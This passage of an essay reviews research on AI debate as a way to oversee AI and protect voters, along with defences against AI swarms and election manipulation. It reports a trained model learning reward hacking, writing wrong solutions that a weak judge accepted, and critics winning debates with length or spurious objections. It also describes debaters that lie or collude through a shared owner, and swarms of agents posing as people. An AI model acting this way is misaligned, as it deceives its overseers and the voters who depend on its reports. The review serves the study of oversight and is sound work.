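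Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ is therefore better.

Suppose that 20 of 30 studies find that taxes like this one raise rents, and the prover claims that most studies find this. The claim fails only if at least five of the 20 are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20 percent chance of failing, even if the studies tend to be wrong together. An argument with 20 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 20. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the upper limit on the argument's chance of failing is 20 times 5 percent, or 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

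When an honest prover has no stable argument, it may lose even though its answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for safety, since an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average. For a citizen, this would be a false alarm about a true but delicate argument, and much economic reasoning is delicate in this way. The method is also still a theory of how to train AIs. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original main theorem.

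### Experiments with hidden texts

Future AI may know things that its human judges don't, and researchers usually imitate this by letting the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues did this with human debaters. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges' accuracy rose with the skill of the debaters but fell with the skill of the lone experts.

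In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. The AIs debated for three rounds, and software marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after questioning one AI and 88 percent after a debate. AI judges were right 48, 54 and 76 percent of the time.

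Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard a debate and less accurate when they heard from only one AI. The result is encouraging because AI now far outperforms people at persuasion, and the result suggests that this skill can help judges find the truth when an AI faces an equally persuasive opponent.

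However, much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Judges did better with a debate than with a lone AI that argued for a random answer. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges to quote, judges did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

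Kenton and colleagues also ran a test closer to how people use an advisor, in which the AI chose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, the AI convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge was a little less likely to accept a right answer and much more likely to reject a wrong one.

### Contested claims and judges with opinions

Voters often have an opinion before they hear any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. After giving a first answer, they either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned answer. The AIs could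 cite scientific sources, and each session took about 11 minutes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about unfamiliar technologies, and the researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often human judges were right without help and then with it.

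| Experiment | Two AIs in a debate | One AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% to 88% | 60% to 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but much less when no hidden story contained the answer. The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues finished only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. They had started out much less accurate than the people who talked with a single AI. One group had roughly 90 people and the other 80, so the difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

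The results for skeptics are fairly reassuring. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debates raised accuracy by 7 points for both skeptics and people with mainstream views. A lone AI raised skeptics' accuracy by 5 points but lowered the mainstream group's by 7.5, so debate had a clear advantage only for the mainstream group. When a lone AI argued for the wrong answer, it persuaded about half of the people who had started with the right answer to abandon it.

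The comparison favors debate, because the lone AI was wrong half the time and a real advisor should do better. People chose correctly about 84 percent of the time when the lone AI argued for the correct answer, and 37 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If people respond in the same way to an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time, they will be right about 79 percent of the time (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37), compared with 70 percent after a debate. An advisor that was right about 70 percent of the time would do as well as debate.

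Debate therefore limits the harm from an advisor that is often wrong or disloyal, but people who already have a reliable advisor would do worse if they replaced its advice with debates. Users seldom know which kind they have, so a sensible compromise might be to ask for a debate only when a question is important and they have some reason to doubt the advisor's answer.

### When persuasion beats truth

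Debate works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true and false answers in conversations with people. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive either way. Falsehoods did worse only when people were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI improves. Each conversation involved only one AI, so an opponent might restore some of the advantage, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that debate would protect undecided voters.

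Training can teach AIs to win debates by exploiting the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained it to criticize the solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic.

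This is good evidence that debate can make training more honest, at least where answers are either right or wrong. But in preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions improved but the critics learned to win with spurious objections. Human judges may have a similar weakness, since AI persuades people largely by making many claims quickly. So debates for voters would also need strict word limits.

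The evidence is mixed on whether an AI could judge the debate for a busy voter. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on five pairs of models and problems in coding and logic. In its version of debate, one AI proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked its points instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but checking for these two conditions could be a useful test of any advisor meant to judge debates for its user.

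Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. If this is also true for people, a personal advisor wouldn't need to run a full debate. It could send its draft answer to an independent AI and show the user the strongest objection.

### What changes in politics

In the experiments, somebody knew the right answer and could score the judges, but many political questions have no such answer. The two AIs could settle what the rent law allows, but not whether tenants' interests should count for more than landlords'. Irving and colleagues themselves found it easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions. Debate might still expose a false premise or an inconsistency, but it would not solve the problem Wei Dai raised, that moral philosophy has no agreed standard for a good argument.

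On subjective questions, the verdict could reflect the debaters' own leanings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters were more persuasive on such questions when they argued for positions that matched their prior beliefs. The judge in that experiment was also an AI, so human judges might respond differently. But if both debaters are copies of a model that leans left, the conservative side could consistently get the weaker advocate, even though the debate would look balanced.

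Copies of one model may also share factual errors. If both debaters mistakenly believe that the rent law has no exception for taxes, neither will mention the exception. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges and found that errors can spread among copies. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 16.5 percent of judges who were in the minority with the right answer abandoned it during discussion, while only 8.6 percent of those in the minority with a wrong answer corrected it. Discussion favored the right answer on panels of different models with different assigned personalities, where 11.1 percent of minority judges abandoned a right answer and 27.8 percent corrected a wrong one.

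Using debaters from different companies should therefore help, although different models sometimes make the same mistakes. It would also protect against a disloyal owner. A company that runs both debaters can instruct them to avoid a subject, and then neither will raise it to beat the other. Irving and colleagues rely on each debater gaining from the other's loss, and a shared owner can easily remove that incentive.

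But AIs from different companies may not be equally capable, and Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways its opponent can't refute. A debate between a campaign's expensive model and a voter's free one would have this problem. The organizer would have to choose debaters that are independent but closely matched.

Debate can also do harm when the facts are clear, because it gives the false answer a capable advocate whom some people will believe. Among the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment, about 13 percent of those who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one after a debate. If the election office can confirm that a polling station is open, a claim that it has closed should be checked with the office rather than debated.

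Time is another obstacle. At 11 minutes per claim, a voter who wanted to check 20 claims before an election would need more than three and a half hours. The people who did this in experiments were paid and had agreed to consider both sides. Partisans at home could stop after reading their own side's argument.

### Civic questions that debate might suit

Debate seems most promising when a short passage in a trustworthy document can settle the dispute, as in the experiments with hidden stories. It is less suitable when the answer depends on a long chain of assumptions, and it can't resolve a conflict of values.

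| Question | What the judge could check | How well debate might work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bill exempt small landlords? | A clause in the bill | Well |
| Did the candidate vote to close the library? | The council's minutes | Well |
| Have similar taxes raised rents elsewhere? | The methods and results of many studies | Fairly well, if the studies are independent |
| How much will rents rise by 2035? | A few assumptions out of hundreds | Poorly, because a flaw is easy to hide |
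| Is it fair to tax landlords more than homeowners? | Facts that each side relies on | Only as a way to expose factual errors |

The second question shows that even a dispute well suited to debate can mislead voters. The candidate may have voted to close one library in order to keep three others open. A voter who judges only whether the vote took place will get a true answer that leaves a false impression. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by letting a debater challenge an argument's overall implication as well as its individual claims. A debate for voters would need the same rule, although it is often harder to judge whether an implication is misleading than whether a vote took place.

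For questions that affect many voters, a panel of citizens could watch the debate on everyone's behalf. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several human judges and gave confident votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve on their individual answers. If 100,000 voters each spent 11 minutes on a claim, together they would need about 18,000 hours, while a panel of 12 would need just over two. Other voters would still have to trust the panel, and a panel with 65 percent accuracy would be wrong on about one claim in three.

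## From protecting one citizen to protecting an election

A personal AI advisor could work well for nearly everyone who has one and still leave an election vulnerable to manipulation. The election's result also depends on people who have no advisor, and on whether different advisors make the same mistakes.

### Voters without an advisor

Suppose advisors halve the effect of manipulative messages on their users, and 60 percent of voters have one. If all voters are equally easy to sway, the number of votes changed by manipulation falls by 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5). But if the 40 percent without advisors would have accounted for 70 percent of the changed votes even when nobody had an advisor, advisors affect only the remaining 30 percent, and the total falls by 15 percent (0.3 × 0.5).

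That difference could decide a close race. Suppose a candidate would win an honest campaign by 1.5 points, and manipulation would shift the margin 2 points against the candidate if nobody had an advisor. If advisors reduce that shift by 30 percent, it falls to 1.4 points and the candidate still wins. If they reduce it by 15 percent, it falls only to 1.7 points and the candidate loses.

An attacker who can tell which voters have no advisor might do even better by sending every message to them. If messages kept working equally well on the same people, the attacker would lose nothing. In practice, repeated messages probably become somewhat less effective.

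Advisors may also protect people who don't have one. Suppose each person who believes a rumor convinces 1.3 others on average, so the rumor keeps spreading. If advisors cut that average by 30 percent, to 0.91, the rumor dies out. This helps only against claims that spread from person to person, and it helps less if people without advisors mostly know others without them.

Christiano's expectation that the most easily manipulated people would "drop out" for a time doesn't hold for voters. A citizen who is fooled in one election still has a full vote in the next, whereas someone who loses their savings to a fraud has less left to lose. A democracy can't fix this by excluding people who seem easy to fool. Southern US states used literacy tests, supposedly a check on voters' competence, to keep Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

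Protecting an election therefore means reaching people who may have little interest in AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49 percent used chatbots in February. The share was 66 percent among people under 30 but 23 percent among those 65 and older, who vote at higher rates. It was 66 percent among people with upper incomes and 41 percent among those with lower incomes. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Republicans and Democrats used chatbots about equally, which is reassuring because protection that mostly reached one party's supporters could itself tilt the result.

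Using a chatbot occasionally is also very different from relying on an advisor. In the Pew survey, about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, and only 13 percent got news from them. A March survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026) suggests that daily use is lower. In that survey, 49 percent of adults had used no AI service in the past week, and only 16 percent of the rest, or about 8 percent of all adults, had used one on six or seven days.

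Few people pay for AI themselves. In the Ipsos survey, 4 percent of adults paid for ChatGPT, 3 percent for Gemini and 1 percent for Claude. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found that about 3 percent of Bank of America's customer households paid for AI services, with households earning more than $125,000 and younger people making up the largest share. But Consumer Edge's *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens* reports that the share of cardholders who pay for AI roughly doubled in a year and grew in every income group.

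People with different incomes also use different services. The research group Epoch AI combined three surveys from March and April 2026 and found that 80 percent of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000, compared with 60 percent for ChatGPT, 37 percent for Meta AI and 50 percent of all US adults. These differences matter for elections only if some services protect people better than others. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, a weak monitor stopped nearly as much manipulation as a strong one, so a free advisor might be adequate against crude attacks. The larger inequality may be between people who have an advisor they can trust and people who don't.

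A government or phone maker could narrow that gap by giving everyone an advisor that is switched on by default, but most voters might then depend on the same one.

### Advisors that fail together

Suppose half of all voters use the same advisor, and its slant raises their support for a party by 2 points. The party's overall support then rises by 1 point, enough to change many close elections.

Now suppose all voters are split evenly among 50 advisors. Each advisor still shifts its users by 2 points, but is equally likely to favor either of two parties, regardless of which party the others favor. Most of the shifts then cancel out, and the overall result typically moves by only about 0.3 points (2/√50).

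The slants cancel much less if they are correlated. If r is the average correlation between any two advisors' slants, the typical movement is 2 × √(r + (1 − r)/50).

| Average correlation between slants | Typical movement of the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 0.7 points |
| 0.39 | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 2.0 points |

The value 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured how often AI models make mistakes on the same questions. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors were so closely correlated that the nine together gave only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper did not test political slant, so applying 0.39 to it is only an illustration.

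Real slants could cancel out even less than this. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned left, by similar amounts. If all 50 advisors lean the same way by the same amount, 50 are no better than one. To the extent that advisors instead adapt to each user's politics, they would change the election result less but move voters further apart.

Advisors can also share factual errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a test with three wrong options per question, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As advisors improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

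Consulting several advisors and following the majority may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, though, at least one model had the right answer. A voter who notices that advisors disagree and then reads the law may do better than one who follows the majority.

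Choosing advisors from different companies helps less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

For example, suppose each advisor accepts 20 percent of false claims and r is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one of their methods. Both advisors then accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26, the average across families, reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping r at 0.36 but halving each advisor's error rate reduces it to 4.2 percent.

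The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity in two ways. Mixing families lowered shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method but raised them from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with the other. All 15 models were open-weight, so the figures may differ for the most popular assistants.

Today's market is much closer to one dominant advisor than to 50 equal ones. In the Ipsos survey, 31 percent of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 21 percent had used Gemini, while no other service exceeded 11 percent. If an advisor used by 31 percent of voters had a slant that shifted those voters' result by 2 points, the overall result would move by about 0.6 points.

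One advantage of concentration is that outsiders can examine a dominant advisor closely. Users and journalists soon noticed the changes to Grok in 2025, but might have missed them in one of 50 obscure advisors. More choice will reduce the risk only if the advisors differ in their training, instructions and sources, and if somebody audits the smaller ones too.

### A consensus that one reader can't check

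Some attacks work by misrepresenting how many people hold an opinion. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns of large groups of AI agents that pose as separate people. Each agent keeps a stable identity and remembers past conversations. The agents pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, and can work across several platforms with little human supervision.

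Suppose a shopkeeper thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bus lane will hurt trade, and that each independent local opinion saying it will should multiply the odds by 1.2. Twenty such opinions would multiply the odds by about 38 and raise the chance to 97 percent. But if one operator wrote all 20, they should count as one opinion at most, which would raise the chance to only 55 percent.

Each of those posts may be calm and accurate, so an advisor that checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Only the apparent number of people behind them is false. Counting the posts by topic wouldn't reveal this, because 20 real neighbors who oppose the lane would produce the same pattern. The evidence that could distinguish the two cases, such as when the accounts were created and whether they share devices, is mostly in the platform's records.

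Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" to protect individual users. Platforms would label posts that probably came from a swarm, briefly explain the label, and let users hide these posts or move them down their feeds. Posts could be scored on the user's device to protect privacy, and anonymized feedback from many users would contribute to a public warning system.

This is close to a personal AI advisor, but the platform has to provide it and voters have to turn it on. A system that pools users' reports can detect more than a single advisor can, but it also gives attackers another target. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that swarms could file false reports to clear their own propaganda and get opponents' posts flagged.

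Even an excellent advisor couldn't prevent some harms. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that harass a politician or journalist until that person withdraws from public life. Voters' advisors might hide every abusive post, but voters would still lose a candidate who quit. Some attackers may want people to discover their swarms, because people who know that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones. An advisor that keeps warning its user about fake accounts could add to that distrust.

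The parity argument is also weaker here, because the honest side can't use the method that makes the attack work, even if its AI is equally good. Schroeder and colleagues point out that honest groups would have to impersonate people and deceive readers to answer with swarms of their own.

It is uncertain how much damage swarms would do. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, which people ran by hand, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. If exposure is that concentrated, an advisor used by 60 percent of the public might cover most of the people who need it or hardly any of them. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale, and they expect campaigns that combine human organizers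 with AI to come first.

### Deposits and liability for senders

The deposits and legal liability that Christiano imagined for senders could work even if a defender noticed harm late or only occasionally, because attackers would lose money on each attempt that was caught.

Suppose a phone network holds a deposit of 10 cents for each political text and keeps it if an independent panel upholds a complaint. A campaign that sends a million texts must deposit $100,000. If the panel upholds complaints about 1 percent of an honest campaign's texts and 20 percent of a deceptive campaign's, the honest campaign loses $1,000 and the deceptive one loses $20,000. The deposit also protects people without advisors, because it makes deceptive texts less profitable to send.

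The deposit would be a much larger obstacle for a tenants' group than for a rich campaign. With $500, the group could text only 5,000 people before it had to wait for refunds. Partisans could also complain about every message from the other side, and the panel would have to decide whether something like the film about the released prisoner was harmful. Deposits therefore seem better suited to false voting instructions and impersonation than to disputed arguments.

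Legal liability requires no payment in advance, but it often comes too late. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, automated calls used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Federal regulators fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million eight months later, and in 2025 a jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. A large fine may deter other consultants, but it did not help voters who had believed the calls. Such a fine would also be hard to collect from an anonymous sender abroad.

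### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A proof of personhood is a credential showing that a real person controls an account, ideally without revealing who that person is. If each person can get only one, an operator who wants to pose as 10,000 people needs 10,000 credentials. The method targets the false headcount directly, so no one has to judge what a post means.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity and origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they call it "no panacea". Millions of people online have no official identification. Collecting fingerprints or face scans puts privacy at risk, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Requiring real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting people post anonymously after verification, with repeat checks to catch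 stolen accounts.

Operators could also rent credentials. Renting 10,000 at $20 each would cost $200,000, which would stop many pranksters and small firms but not a wealthy government. A verified person can still let an AI write every post. Like a provenance mark, a proof of personhood doesn't show whether a message is true.

Schroeder and colleagues also mention symbolic subscription fees. At $1 a month, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $10,000 a month. That might be a bargain for a campaign, since Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded. The fee would also keep some poor people from posting.

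### Detection by platforms

Platforms can look for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be independent. This would protect every user at once. Schroeder and colleagues prefer it to judging content because it doesn't make the platform an arbiter of truth. They want detectors to run continuously, with public audits and access for independent researchers.

Swarms are hard to detect because real movements also coordinate. Suppose 1 percent of a platform's million accounts belong to swarms. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of real users will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones. Platforms could reduce the harm by investigating flagged accounts before acting against them, but a swarm may have achieved its aim by then. Swarms can also vary their slang and posting times to look more like a real movement. Companies that run encrypted messaging services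 can't read the messages to look for swarms.

Platforms may not want to look very hard for fake accounts, because these accounts raise the activity figures that help them sell advertising. Governments could require detection, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials might enforce such rules selectively against platforms they dislike. The researchers instead suggest commercial penalties, such as barring noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. These penalties would give platforms a reason to act, though somebody would still have to decide which ones had complied.

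### Corrections that everyone can see

If a false text about a polling station spreads through one district, the election office can publish a correction and ask phone networks to send it to everyone there. The correction reaches people who don't have advisors, and journalists and both parties can check it because it is public. Personal advisors could also show voters the correction when the false text arrives, in case they missed the announcement.

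Corrections are harder to get right when the claim is political and disputed. Schroeder and colleagues discuss AI agents that would answer manipulation with clearly labeled counter-messages, and call this perhaps the most perilous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would therefore allow the agents only under independent oversight, with public criteria, and only after someone had verified the manipulation. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would publish verified reports of incidents. These reports would be more credible than a government's word, but careful verification could easily take longer than the last week of a campaign.

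Online corrections also miss people who are offline. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. A false story that starts online can still reach offline voters through radio and conversation, and by then it may have lost any clues that a machine wrote it. A correction on community radio might protect more of them than any personal AI advisor could.

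### Threats beyond persuasion

*The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2025) divides AI's possible effects on democracy into three groups. Epistemic effects change how well citizens can make informed choices, material effects change elections and other working parts of government, and foundational effects change the principles democracy depends on, such as holding leaders accountable. The shield assumption mainly concerns epistemic effects, so even a perfect shield would leave much of the danger in place.

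Summerfield and colleagues describe EagleAI, a tool that activists have used to challenge large numbers of voter registrations on weak evidence. If an election office can review 200 challenges a day and receives 20,000 five days before the deadline, it can examine only 1,000 of them in time. A voter whom nobody has manipulated could still lose the chance to vote. A personal advisor might help by checking its user's registration every week, but people without advisors would be the most exposed. The office would also still need enough staff to resolve the challenges.

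AI could also weaken accountability if leaders blame machines for their decisions, or concentrate power by letting a few people run a large bureaucracy. Personal advisors could explain these changes to voters but not reverse them. Summerfield and colleagues reject both "exuberant optimism" and "despairing pessimism", and argue that people should design AI and democratic institutions to fit together. In the 2024 draft of their paper, they judged AI to be about as persuasive as humans. That judgment is now out of date, so the epistemic risks look more serious than they did then.

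Some of the benefits they describe come from helping citizens talk to one another. In one experiment, an AI suggested more polite wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions, and when they did, the conversations improved and participants showed more respect for each other's right to disagree. In another experiment, an AI wrote statements meant to win broad support within a group. People preferred these to statements written by humans, and the groups moved closer to agreement.

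Tools like these don't require anyone to decide which messages a citizen should see. But an AI that brings a group closer to agreement also changes people's opinions, and whoever runs it could have it word the compromise to favor one side.
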